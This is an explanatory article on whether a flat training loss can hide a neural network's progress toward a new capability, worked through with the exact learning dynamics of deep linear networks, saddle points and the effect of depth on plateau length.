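# Can a flat training loss hide progress toward a capability? Deep linear networks as a model

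## Training loss, plateaus and what a loss monitor is for

Training loss measures how far a model's predictions are from the correct answers in its training data. Plotted against training time, it usually falls steeply at first and then more slowly, but sometimes it goes flat for a long stretch, called a plateau, and then drops. During a plateau, the model may have stopped learning, or it may be moving towards a new capability, meaning a task it can perform at a stated level when tested. The difference matters most to people who train large models and want to know in advance when one is about to gain a dangerous capability. Deep linear networks, a simplified kind of neural network, are the simplest setting in which long plateaus occur and mathematicians can solve the training process exactly.

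### The loss and how training lowers it

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It computes an output from an input through one or more layers of multiplication and addition. A loss function measures the gap between that output and the correct answer as a single number, and training adjusts the weights to reduce its average.

Squared error, the simplest loss function for numerical answers, squares the difference between each prediction and the correct value, so large errors count for much more than small ones. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* works through five examples with correct values 7, 5, 8, 4 and 9, for which a model predicts 6, 4, 11, 6 and 8. The squared differences add up to 16, and the prediction of 11 accounts for 9 of them.

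Cross-entropy suits tasks where the model picks from a list, such as choosing the next word of a text. The model assigns each option a probability, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct option. The loss is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.01 at 0.99. Cross-entropy therefore measures confidence as well as correctness, and a model can be correct and still have a high loss. For example, if there are 31 options and the model puts 4 per cent on the correct one and 3.2 per cent on each of the others, its top choice is right, but its loss is 3.22. That is not much below 3.43, the loss from guessing with equal probability on every option. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) point out in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* that a network that gets every training example right can have any cross-entropy below the guessing value.

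Gradient descent is the standard way to lower the loss. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Each training step moves every weight a little way in the downhill direction:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for its gradient, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the step size. Each step usually uses a small random batch of examples, which makes the measured loss fluctuate from step to step.

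Theorists prefer to let the steps become infinitely small. The jumps then merge into a smooth path called gradient flow, which obeys $d\theta/dt = -\nabla L(\theta)$. The loss can never rise along that path, and theorists can analyze it with calculus. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) take this limit before solving anything in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. Gradient flow is an approximation. According to *Rod Flow* (2026), it tracks gradient descent accurately early in training, while the curvature of the loss in its sharpest direction stays below $2/\eta$. Once the curvature reaches that value, the loss under gradient descent starts to spike and fluctuate.

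A low training loss can come from memorising the examples. Engineers therefore also compute the loss on data kept out of training, called the held-out loss. A model is overfitting if its training loss keeps falling while its held-out loss rises. The distinction between the two losses disappears when no example is used twice. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) uses a fresh batch at every training step, so training loss and test loss essentially coincide.

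Engineers also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Anyone with a checkpoint can later test the model in ways that would be too slow to repeat at every step.

### Plateaus and loss monitors

People watch the loss largely because training already computes it at every step to get the gradient. A capability test requires a checkpoint, a set of questions, a way to grade the answers, and someone who thought to test for that capability. The loss also reflects small improvements that a pass-or-fail test would miss. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, note that loss curves are smooth for most of training, and developers can forecast the overall loss of a large language model from smaller runs. Kumar (2026), in *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, calls the training curve "the most common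 readout of learning".

It is less clear how to read a flat loss curve, because some training runs have converged and others will still improve. Google's glossary describes both cases. Its entry on training loss treats a flat slope as a sign of convergence, meaning that more training will not improve the model. Its entry on convergence warns that in deep learning the loss sometimes stays almost constant for many iterations before it descends, which can give "a false sense of convergence".

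A plateau is a stretch of training in which the loss changes by no more than a stated small fraction. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan divide the highest loss in the stretch by the lowest and subtract one; if the result is at most 0.1, they have a 10 per cent plateau. Other work uses 5 per cent or 1 per cent. Because the measure is relative, the same absolute fall is a larger change when the loss is low. A fall from 2.00 to 1.99 is a change of half a per cent, while a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 is a change of 100 per cent. A plateau describes only the loss over that stretch, so the weights may still be moving and the model may still be able to improve.

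A loss monitor is a rule that triggers an alarm or further tests based on the loss curve alone. For example, developers might run the full set of capability tests whenever the loss has fallen by 3 per cent within a thousand steps. The monitor is meant to catch the point at which the model could first pass a given test. If the alarm comes at step 40,000 and the model could first pass at step 46,000, the developers have a lead time of 6,000 steps to prepare. A missed event is a capability that appears with no alarm before it, and a false alarm is an alarm in a run where the capability never appears.

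A more sensitive rule misses fewer events but produces more false alarms, so any evaluation of a monitor has to count both misses and false alarms. Overall accuracy is not an adequate measure, because it can be high even when every event is missed. In an example from Google's glossary, a forecaster in a city with 25 snowy days per century who says "no snow" every day is right 99.93 per cent of the time but has no predictive power. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be just as accurate if dangerous capabilities were as rare as that snow.

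When the loss is flat and the monitor has raised no alarm, somebody has to decide how much reassurance to take from that. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) find very little in it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks. They write that most abrupt changes in a language model's abilities are too small to show in the slope of the overall loss, so a flat slope is no evidence that none has happened.

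### Three ways a flat loss could mislead

That warning covers only one way for a flat loss to mislead. There are two others, with different costs and different remedies.

**Latent progress** is change in the weights or internal features that brings a later drop in loss closer while hardly altering the network's outputs. Similarly, a crew digging a tunnel makes progress even though no cars can get through until the last metre of rock is gone. Kumar (2026), in *Awakening of the Buddha*, trained small nonlinear networks on problems where the answer depends on only a few of the many directions in the input. In one set of fifty runs, the average overlap between the directions the network relied on and the correct ones rose from 0.028 to 0.986 (1 would be perfect) within the first 200 of 20,000 updates, while the loss stayed close to its starting value of one. To test whether the internal features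 were useful, Kumar froze them, fitted a new output layer on top and measured the error. The error after this refit fell from 0.829 to 0.455 over the same 200 updates, whereas the network's own loss came down only later. This is a clear example of latent progress, though the setting is idealised because training used exact averages over all possible inputs rather than a finite sample.

Gopalani and Hu found something similar in a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind language models. They trained it to add neighbouring numbers in a list. Between steps 50 and 150 the loss barely fell, yet the share of the network's attention going to the relevant numbers rose noticeably. The network had already learned the easiest part of the task, copying the first number, so its outputs were not completely stuck.

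During latent progress, a test of the model's answers would find almost no sign of the capability, so a loss monitor has not missed an event. However, someone who could see the internal change would have an earlier warning.

The situation is worse when **the capability is already there but contributes too little to the average loss to be visible**. In a simple model from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a network learns separate skills, each of which the data call for with some frequency $p_i$. The loss is roughly the sum of the $p_i$ for the skills it has not yet learned. A skill needed in one prediction out of ten thousand can therefore go from absent to perfect and lower the loss by only 0.0001. If the frequencies range from common to very rare and the network learns the common skills first, the total loss can decline smoothly even though each skill arrives suddenly.

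According to *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, the loss of real language models on individual pieces of text drops and rises suddenly while their loss on the whole corpus falls smoothly. Even a single example's loss can hide progress, because the example may draw on several skills. When Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a model to add three-digit numbers and grouped the examples by the shape of their loss curves, the groups corresponded to the position of the digit. The skill of carrying a digit showed up only when they also split each example's loss by the direction in which the weights were moving. Researchers dispute how many of the sudden jumps reported in language models are real and how many come from the way the tests are scored. Where a jump is real, though, the model has gained an ability that a test would reveal but the loss monitor did not show.

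The last possibility is **better performance on unseen data while the training loss is flat**. Similarly, if a student who has memorized the answers to all the past exam papers later begins to understand the subject, only a new paper would show it. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan produced this effect in networks learning to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 31. They fixed a window in advance, from update 4,500 to update 12,000, and ran the experiment twenty times. In every run, the network got all its training examples right throughout the window, and the training loss varied by between 6.33 and 7.81 per cent. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose from zero to above 90 per cent.

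The training method helped keep the weights moving while the loss was flat. Apart from weight decay, it takes steps of fixed length however small the gradient becomes, whereas ordinary gradient descent slows down as the gradient vanishes. The remedy is easy, because held-out tests detect this kind of change as it happens. The problem can't arise when every training batch is fresh, because the training loss is then already a loss on unseen data.

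One run can contain more than one of these. In the remainder experiment, a refit on the frozen features reached 90 per cent held-out accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network itself did, so latent progress came before the improvement on unseen data. A checkpoint from the middle of a plateau is usually enough to tell the cases apart. If the model fails the capability test but a refit passes, the progress is latent. If the model passes on examples it has never seen, it already has the capability, and comparing held-out loss with training loss helps show whether averaging hid it or the training examples had stopped being informative.

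### Why study deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in a row, with nothing in between:

$$f(x) = W_L W_{L-1} \cdots W_1 x$$

Ordinary networks put a nonlinear operation between the layers, such as setting negative values to zero. A deep linear network omits this operation, so its output is linear in its input. Its training is still nonlinear in the weights, because the network multiplies its weight matrices together, so the effect of changing one depends on the current size of all the others. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) stresses that extra layers dramatically change the course of learning, even though they add nothing to what the network can represent.

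Saxe and colleagues showed that deep linear networks go through long plateaus with little apparent improvement, followed by rapid drops in error, much as nonlinear networks do in simulations. For certain starting weights, they also found exact formulas for the whole course of training. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues compare such solvable cases to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, which physicists use to build intuition about real systems that are mostly far more complex. The theory is less complete for nonlinear networks. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists proofs of the same alternation of plateaus and drops for linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks on particular training data, but describes the full course of training in deeper networks as an open problem.

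*Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, recounts the proof that for deep linear networks with squared error, every local minimum is also a global one, and every other point where the gradient is zero is a saddle point, from which the loss can still fall in some direction. So if a deep linear network is on a plateau above its lowest possible loss, the loss will eventually drop, barring exceptional starting weights, but this may not hold for a large language model.

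A deep linear network can only represent linear functions, because its matrices multiply together into a single matrix that does the same job. Doubling the input therefore doubles the output. Saxe and colleagues say that such a network will perform poorly on complex real-world problems. It cannot even compute "one or the other but not both" from two yes-or-no inputs. It also cannot add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 31, at least in the form of the task that Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used. A linear network has to give each number a fixed score for every possible answer, whatever the other number is, and no choice of scores gives the correct answer the highest total for every pair.

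## How a two-layer linear network learns one mode at a time

The smallest deep linear network has two weight matrices, and two are already enough to produce a plateau. Saxe and colleagues began with this case, a network with a single hidden layer between input and output:

$$\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$$

$W_1$ turns the input $x$ into the activity of the hidden units, and $W_2$ turns that activity into the prediction $\hat{y}$. The two matrices may hold millions of weights, all of which affect one another during training. Under certain conditions, though, the training dynamics separate into many copies of one small equation. Each copy describes how the network learns one pattern in the data, and its exact solution stays nearly flat for a long time, then rises quickly.

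### From weight matrices to modes

Take the loss to be half the squared error, averaged over the training examples. Gradient flow then changes the two matrices according to

$$\tau \frac{dW_1}{dt} = W_2^{T}\left(\Sigma_{yx} - W_2W_1\Sigma_{x}\right), \qquad \tau \frac{dW_2}{dt} = \left(\Sigma_{yx} - W_2W_1\Sigma_{x}\right)W_1^{T}$$

Here $t$ counts training steps, $\tau$ is 1 divided by the learning rate, and the superscript $T$ denotes the transpose. The data affect training only through two matrices of averages. $\Sigma_x$ holds the average product of every pair of inputs, and $\Sigma_{yx}$, the input-output correlation matrix, holds the average product of every output with every input. Two data sets with the same matrices would give identical training runs from the same starting weights, even if they shared no examples.

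The expression in brackets is the part of the input-output relationship that the network still has wrong. It drives the changes in both $W_1$ and $W_2$, but in each matrix's equation it is multiplied by the other matrix, which causes the plateau.

The first simplification is to assume that the inputs are whitened, meaning that each has an average square of one and no two are correlated. Engineers often whiten data during preprocessing. With whitened inputs, $\Sigma_x$ is the identity matrix and drops out of the equations, so $\Sigma_{yx}$ contains everything the network can learn from the data.

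The next step is to break $\Sigma_{yx}$ into simple pieces with the singular value decomposition, a standard operation that works on any matrix:

$$\Sigma_{yx} = s_1\, q_1 v_1^{T} + s_2\, q_2 v_2^{T} + \cdots$$

Each term pairs one input pattern $v$ with one output pattern $q$, and means that the more the input resembles $v$, the more of $q$ the output should contain. The singular value $s$ gives the size of this effect. The input patterns are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the output patterns, so no two terms overlap. Each pair of patterns is called a mode, and $s$ is its strength.

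Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, illustrate these modes with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The input identifies the item, and the network has to predict its properties, such as whether it can move or has petals. One mode is the same for all four items and carries their average properties. Another is positive for the two animals and negative for the two plants, and its output pattern is positive for moving and negative for having roots. The other two modes distinguish the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose. For the table of seven properties they used in simulations, the strengths of the four modes are in the ratio 2.65 to 1.73 to 1 to 1. The animal-plant mode is stronger than the canary-salmon mode because it accounts for more of the table.

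### The equation for one mode

A network can express a mode only if both layers carry it. Let $a$ be how strongly the first layer passes the mode's input pattern into the hidden layer, and $b$ how strongly the second layer turns that hidden activity into the output pattern. The product $u = ab$ is the mode's amplitude, or how much of the mode the network currently expresses. The network has learned the mode when $u$ reaches $s$.

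Now suppose that each mode has its own direction in the hidden layer, perpendicular to those of the other modes, and that the two layers use the same direction for the same mode. The modes then have no influence on one another, and each obeys

$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s - ab), \qquad \tau \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s - ab)$$

Multiplying the equation for $a$ by $a$, and the equation for $b$ by $b$, gives the same right-hand side. So $a^2$ and $b^2$ always grow at the same rate, and the difference between them never changes. If both weights start out tiny, that difference is tiny too, and it becomes negligible as the weights grow. It is therefore reasonable to set $a = b$, which makes both $a^2$ and $b^2$ equal to $u$. The product rule of calculus then gives an equation for the amplitude alone:

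$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = (a^2 + b^2)(s - u) = 2u\,(s - u)$$

The factor $u$ slows growth at the beginning, and the factor $(s-u)$, which is what remains to be learned, slows it at the end. A network with one weight matrix has no factor like $u$. Its amplitude $w$ follows $\tau\, dw/dt = s - w$, so it rises fastest at the start and never has a plateau.

Suppose the strength is 2 and the amplitude is one millionth, with $a$ and $b$ both equal to 0.001. The remaining error is almost exactly 2. In a one-matrix network, the gradient for the weight would equal that error. In the two-layer network, the gradient for each weight is the error times the other weight, or about 0.002. Since the amplitude is the product of the two weights, it grows at a rate of about 0.001 × 0.002 + 0.001 × 0.002 = 0.000004, which is 500,000 times slower than in the one-matrix network. If both weights were exactly zero,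 the amplitude would not grow at all, because that point is a saddle point.

Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this the dynamical feedback principle. The size of each layer sets how fast the other grows, so growth in either speeds up both. While $u$ is much smaller than $s$, the amplitude therefore grows exponentially, roughly as $u_0 e^{2st/\tau}$, where $u_0$ is its starting value. It doubles every $0.35\,\tau/s$. Growing from one millionth to one takes about twenty doublings, and the first ten only bring the amplitude to a thousandth. Relative to its size, the amplitude grows as fast at the start of the plateau as it ever does.

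The equation can be solved by collecting everything that involves $u$ on one side and integrating. The time needed to get from $u_0$ to $u$ is

$$t = \frac{\tau}{2s}\,\ln\frac{u\,(s-u_0)}{u_0\,(s-u)}$$

and turning this around gives the whole course of learning:

$$u(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/u_0}$$

This is the S-shaped logistic curve, which also describes a population that grows exponentially until it runs out of room. Putting $u = s/2$ into the formula for the time gives the moment at which the network has half learned the mode:

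$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\,\ln\left(\frac{s}{u_0} - 1\right)$$

The strength is in the denominator, so doubling it roughly halves the wait. The starting amplitude matters much less because the wait depends on its logarithm. Making it a thousand times smaller adds $3.45\,\tau/s$ to the wait but doesn't change how long the rise takes, which is $2.2\,\tau/s$ from 10 to 90 per cent of full strength. Saxe and colleagues proved in their 2018 paper that the rise's share of the total training time shrinks to zero as the starting amplitude does. In a one-matrix network, by contrast, the rise takes up nearly all of the training time, and every mode takes about the same time.

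### An example with two modes

Suppose a data set has two modes, with strengths 2 and 1, and both amplitudes start at 0.000001. We measure time in units of $\tau$, so $\tau = 1$. At a learning rate of 0.001, one unit is 1,000 training steps.

Because the modes do not overlap, each makes its own contribution to the loss, equal to half the square of what remains to be learned:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(2-u_1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-u_2)^2$$

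The loss here has no constant term for what a linear function cannot predict, though with real data it usually would. It starts at 2.5, with 2 from the stronger mode and 0.5 from the weaker. The formula for the half-learned time gives $\tfrac14 \ln(1{,}999{,}999) \approx 3.63$ for the stronger mode and $\tfrac12 \ln(999{,}999) \approx 6.91$ for the weaker mode.

| Time | Amplitude of the mode with strength 2 | Amplitude of the mode with strength 1 | Loss |
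|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 2.500 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.00005 | 2.494 |
| 3 | 0.151 | 0.0004 | 2.210 |
| 3.63 | 1.006 | 0.0014 | 0.993 |
| 4.5 | 1.941 | 0.0080 | 0.494 |
| 5.5 | 1.999 | 0.056 | 0.445 |
| 6.91 | 2.000 | 0.501 | 0.124 |
| 9 | 2.000 | 0.985 | 0.0001 |

The loss falls by about a quarter of one per cent in the first two units of time, then by more than three quarters between times 3 and 4.5. It stays near 0.5 for a while, changing by about 5 per cent between times 4.3 and 5, before dropping again. A one-matrix network trained on the same data would reduce the loss to 0.34 by time 1 without a pause, and would by then have learned 63 per cent of each mode.

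At time 4.5, the weaker mode's amplitude is about 0.008, some 8,000 times its starting value of one millionth, and about 65 per cent of the time until it is half learned has passed. Yet the loss is still about 0.49, nearly all of it from the weaker mode. When $u$ is small, a mode's contribution $\tfrac12(s-u)^2$ is almost exactly $\tfrac12 s^2 - su$, so the 8,000-fold increase lowers the loss by only 0.008, or 1.6 per cent of the mode's original contribution. Whether such a small fall is detectable depends on how noisy the loss is.

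This is latent progress in its simplest form: the network's outputs still contain only 0.8 per cent of the weaker mode.

The two drops are separate only because the strengths are far enough apart. If the strengths were 2 and 1.9, the half-learned times would be 3.63 and 3.80. Each rise takes more than one unit of time, so the two drops would merge into one, and nobody could tell from the loss curve that the network had learned two things. Smaller starting weights increase the time between the drops. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) includes a theorem that, under gradient flow with infinitesimal starting weights, any difference in strength leaves an interval in which the network has fully learned one mode while the next is still negligible. *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks* (2019) proves that vanishingly small starting weights also tend to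 force one-at-a-time learning when gradient descent takes discrete steps.

Learning modes in order of strength can make individual answers temporarily worse. In the example with the animals and plants, suppose the network is asked whether a salmon can fly, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. Once the network has learned the mode that all four items share, it answers 0.25, because one item in four can fly. After it learns the difference between animals and plants, its answer rises to 0.5, because one of the two animals can fly. The answer falls back to 0 only when the network learns to distinguish the canary from the salmon. The total loss falls throughout, but the error on this question grows twice before it disappears. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to the false beliefs that young children sometimes hold, such as that worms have bones. They also prove that a one-matrix network never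 makes such errors.

### What the solution assumes

The S-shaped curve is exact only under several conditions, and some of them matter more than others.

The plateau depends on the starting weights being small in both layers. Suppose the first layer's weight for a mode starts at 1 and the second layer's at 0.000001. The amplitude is one millionth, as in the example, but $a^2 + b^2$ is now about 1 instead of two millionths, so the amplitude starts to rise immediately, without a plateau. A network's initial outputs alone therefore don't show whether it will go through one. Theorists call the two layers balanced when $a$ and $b$ are equal or nearly equal. Nam and colleagues explain that when the layers are heavily unbalanced, the heavier layer receives almost no gradient and stays nearly fixed, which breaks the feedback between the layers.

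For the same reason, the solution does not cover a network that has already learned a lot when training begins. Saxe and colleagues (2018) warn that learning can then proceed very differently, because the layers may hold unequal amounts of information about a mode and the modes may be strongly coupled.

Each step must also be short compared with the time the network needs to learn its strongest mode, which in the units used here means a learning rate far below $1/s_1$, where $s_1$ is the largest strength. The derivation uses the exact gradient over all the data. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) added the randomness of small batches to the theory and ran simulations. The networks still learned the modes in order of strength, but each mode took longer.

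Whitened inputs are mainly a convenience, but without them "strength" means something different. In a simpler two-layer model that Nam and colleagues solve, each input has its own separate pair of weights, and the learning speed depends on the correct weight multiplied by the average square of the input. The network therefore takes longer to learn an input that is usually close to zero, even if that input matters just as much when it appears. Correlated inputs are harder to handle, because what the network learns then depends on the correlations among inputs as well as those between inputs and outputs.

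The least realistic condition is alignment, which requires the two layers to use the same hidden direction for each mode, and different modes to use perpendicular directions. Random starting weights do not satisfy it. An older exact solution, which Kenji Fukumizu published in 1998, requires balanced layers, but *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) points out that ordinary random weights do not meet that requirement exactly.

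However, there is good reason to expect alignment to develop during training. Saxe and colleagues wrote out the equations without assuming it. For each mode, $a$ and $b$ become lists of weights, one per hidden unit. A cooperative term in the equations makes the two lists for the same mode grow and point in the same direction, while a competitive term pushes the lists for different modes apart until they are perpendicular. In *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) prove for one kind of random start that the directions line up while the loss is still at its initial value, and that the network then learns the modes from strongest to weakest. In general, according to *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, it is not yet clear whether one-at-a-time learning occurs whenever all the modes influence one another.

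### How well the formula fits simulated networks

Saxe and colleagues tested their formula on networks that started from small random weights. They used 32 perpendicular input patterns, each with 1,000 features to predict. They generated the features by passing values down a five-level family tree and flipping them with a probability of 0.1 along the way, so close relatives shared most features. In such data, broad distinctions between large branches have the greatest strengths, so the network should learn them first, according to the formula.

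The linear network had 32 hidden units, and the analytical curves started from amplitudes of one millionth, as in the example above. The researchers plotted seven modes, from the strongest to one of the weakest, and found the formula a reasonable approximation. They also ran 100 simulations from different random weights and compared the half-learned times with the predicted ones. They attribute the delays in the linear network to competition between modes, which the formula leaves out. The axis of their chart extends to 60 per cent of the predicted time, which suggests that the predicted timing was substantially wrong for at least some modes. The formula therefore predicts the order and shape of the rises better than their exact timing.

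They then trained a nonlinear network on the same task, with hidden units that applied tanh, an S-shaped function that maps any number to between −1 and 1. No single matrix describes what such a network does, so they computed the correlations between its outputs and inputs and measured the amplitude of each of the data's modes in those correlations. The amplitudes also rose one after another, in S-shaped curves close to the formula's.

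Saxe and colleagues caution that this similarity is "likely to be problem dependent", and two features of the experiment made it more likely. With perpendicular inputs and as many hidden units as patterns, a linear network can fit any set of target features exactly, so the task did not require a nonlinear network. Tanh also leaves small numbers almost unchanged, so a tanh network that starts with tiny weights behaves almost exactly like a linear one early in training, when the plateau occurs.

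## Why plateaus form and what sets their length

In the two-layer equations, the weights for a mode stop changing only when their product equals the mode's strength, so no error is left, or when both weights are zero, so both gradients are zero. At any point where training would stop, the network has therefore learned each mode completely or not at all. Each plateau is a period of training near one of these points, and its length depends on how quickly the weights move away.

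### Saddle points and how steeply they fall away

The earlier example, with modes of strength 2 and 1, has four kinds of resting point. The network can express neither mode (loss 2.5), only the weaker one (loss 2), only the stronger one (loss 0.5), or both (loss 0). Only the last is a minimum. The other three are saddle points, because increasing both weights of a missing mode together lowers the loss. The example run started near the saddle with loss 2.5 and later lingered near the one with loss 0.5, which produced its two plateaus. It never came near the saddle with loss 2, because the stronger mode grew faster.

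Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks*, trace the result that linear networks have no bad local minima to Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik, who proved it for one hidden layer under some conditions on the data. Kenji Kawaguchi later extended it to deeper networks. These networks do have saddles, however, and some are much harder to leave than others.

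The difference comes from how the loss falls away from the saddle. With two layers, one mode contributes $\tfrac12(s-ab)^2$ to the loss. If both weights equal a small number $\varepsilon$, this contribution is about $s\varepsilon^2$ lower than at the saddle, so the loss curves downward in that direction, with a curvature of $-s$ at the saddle. With three layers, the contribution is $\tfrac12(s-abc)^2$ and the drop is only about $s\varepsilon^3$, so both the slope and the curvature at the saddle are zero in every direction belonging to that mode. For a mode of strength 1 and weights of 0.01, the loss is 0.0001 lower than at the saddle with two layers and 0.000001 lower with three.

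A saddle is strict if the loss has negative curvature in some direction, and non-strict otherwise. With one hidden layer, every saddle is strict. Achour and colleagues worked out exactly which saddles are strict in deeper networks, where both kinds occur. They also trained five-layer linear networks on random input-output pairs, using Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. They started each run near a saddle, at a distance of about 10 per cent of the saddle's size. The networks usually left strict saddles quickly but stayed near non-strict ones for many passes through the data. They warn that someone who stopped training there could not tell the non-strict saddle from a global minimum.

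A real run starts slightly off the saddle, so the curvature is not quite zero. In the three-layer example with weights of 0.01, the most negative curvature is about −0.02, compared with −1 for two layers. The three-layer curvature grows in proportion to the weights.

### From one saddle to the next

Training from very small weights starts near the saddle where the network expresses nothing. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) conjectured that training then passes near a sequence of saddles of increasing rank, where rank is the number of independent input-output patterns the network expresses. The network would express one pattern, then two, and so on until it could fit the data. Each plateau in the loss would correspond to one of the saddles.

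Researchers have proved a theorem about the first passage between saddles. It covers a wide class of losses, including squared error, and networks whose starting weights are independent Gaussian random numbers. As the starting weights shrink towards zero, the path away from the first saddle approaches one that a network with a single unit in each hidden layer could follow, and it leads to a saddle of rank one. The theorem requires the strongest pattern in the initial gradient to be strictly stronger than the rest. For two or three layers, the result holds with probability 1. For more layers, they could prove only a probability of at least one half, because they could not rule out that training gets stuck at the first saddle or at others connected to it. They expect that it doesn't get stuck.

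The later passages are harder to prove. The random start makes the weights leave the first saddle in a typical direction, but they might approach the next one from an unusual direction that makes escape difficult. In networks with three or more layers, the next saddle also has a different shape, because the loss there curves upward in some directions but is flat in those that lead out. The evidence for the full sequence is therefore partly experimental. In one run, Jacot and colleagues trained a four-layer network with 100 units per hidden layer to fill in the missing entries of a 10 × 10 matrix of rank three. The loss went through three plateaus, one for each saddle. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) studies the first escape in nonlinear networks.

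Mathematicians have described the whole sequence in some simpler settings. The two-layer result of Martin and colleagues, described earlier, also gives the timing. The network stays near each saddle for a time proportional to the logarithm of one over the starting scale, then moves to the next in a time that does not depend on that scale. *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* (Min and Vidal, 2025) shows that smaller starting weights also separate the learning times in a related problem, where the two layers share the same weights.

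Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, dropped the requirement that inputs be whitened but used a simpler network. Their two-layer diagonal network has one output and gives each input its own pair of weights, whose product is that input's overall effect. For vanishingly small starting weights, they describe every saddle that training visits and when each jump between saddles occurs, under almost no assumptions about the data.

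Each saddle is the best fit that uses only the inputs currently switched on. During the plateau, the slope of the loss with respect to each unused input's effect adds up over time. An input switches on when its running total reaches $\ln(1/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the size of the starting weights. This total is a form of latent progress because it determines when the next jump will happen, even though the network's predictions barely change during the plateau.

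The inputs do not always switch on one by one and stay on. In an example with two correlated inputs, the correct effects are −0.2 and 2. The network initially gives the first input an effect of 0.2, because its correlation with the second makes it appear helpful. At the next jump, the network switches the first input off and gives the second an effect of 1.6. Only the third jump produces the correct values. The loss falls at every jump, but the number of inputs in use stays at one after the second jump and reaches two only after the third. Pesme and Flammarion also point out that the saddles in their model cannot generally be predicted by assuming, as many researchers do, that training always leaves a saddle in the direction of the most negative curvature.

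When the inputs are nearly uncorrelated and only a few of them matter, with clearly different effects, the sequence is simpler. Each input that matters switches on at a time close to $\ln(1/\alpha)$ divided by the size of its effect, so inputs with larger effects switch on first, and all of them stay on. These results describe the limit of vanishing starting weights and do not establish how small the weights must be for the description to be accurate. In the accompanying experiments, convergence to the limit became much slower after each saddle.

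Saddles describe plateaus in the loss, which need not coincide with plateaus in accuracy. In classification, accuracy depends on which output is largest, regardless of its size. According to *The Accuracy Well* (2026), a linear network with three or more layers can learn to classify correctly while its outputs are still tiny and its loss has hardly changed, before it escapes the saddle in the way Jacot and colleagues describe.

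### How the wait depends on depth

To see what depth does to the length of the wait, consider a network of $D$ weight matrices. Assume again that the inputs are whitened and the layers are aligned. Each layer then contributes one weight to a mode, and the amplitude $u$ is the product of all $D$ weights. The gradient for any one weight is the remaining error multiplied by the other $D-1$ weights. If all of them start at the same value, they remain equal, and each weight $a$ obeys

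$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = a^{D-1}(s-u)$$

Since $u = a^D$, its rate of change is $D a^{D-1}$ times that of $a$. Substituting gives the equation that Saxe and colleagues derived for a network of any depth:

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = D\,u^{2-2/D}\,(s-u)$$

For $D=1$ this becomes the equation without a plateau, and for $D=2$ it gives the S-shaped growth of the two-layer network. For larger $D$, $u$ is raised to a power greater than 1, which makes that factor much smaller when $u$ is far below 1, so growth starts more slowly.

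While $u$ is much smaller than $s$, the factor $(s-u)$ is nearly constant and can be replaced by $s$. Integrating from the starting amplitude $u_0$ then gives the approximate waiting time:

$$t_{\text{wait}} \approx \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\frac{s}{u_0}\quad (D=2), \qquad t_{\text{wait}} \approx \frac{\tau\,u_0^{-(D-2)/D}}{(D-2)\,s}\quad (D\ge 3)$$

Suppose the mode has strength 1 and starts at an amplitude of one millionth. A two-layer network reaches half the mode's full strength after about $7\tau$, and a three-layer network after about $99\tau$. At a learning rate of 0.001, these times are about 7,000 and 99,000 training steps. Both networks take about $2\tau$ to rise from 10 to 90 per cent of full strength, so nearly all the extra time is spent on the plateau.

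The networks in this comparison start with the same amplitude, so the deeper ones need larger individual weights (0.01 for three layers, compared with 0.001 for two). If every weight starts at 0.01 instead, depth makes an even greater difference.

| Weight matrices | Time until half learned, amplitude starting at 0.000001 | Time until half learned, each weight starting at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
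| 2 | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 99 | 99 |
| 4 | 500 | 5,000 |

Making the initial amplitude a thousand times smaller would lengthen the plateau by only about 3.5 units of time in a two-layer network, but would make it ten times longer in a three-layer network.

During the wait, the weights in a two-layer network double at regular intervals, whereas in a three-layer network the first doubling takes half of the wait, the second takes a quarter, and so on. Halfway through the wait, the amplitude is about 1,000 times its starting value with two layers but only 8 times with three. Progress in the deeper network is therefore much harder to see until shortly before the loss drops.

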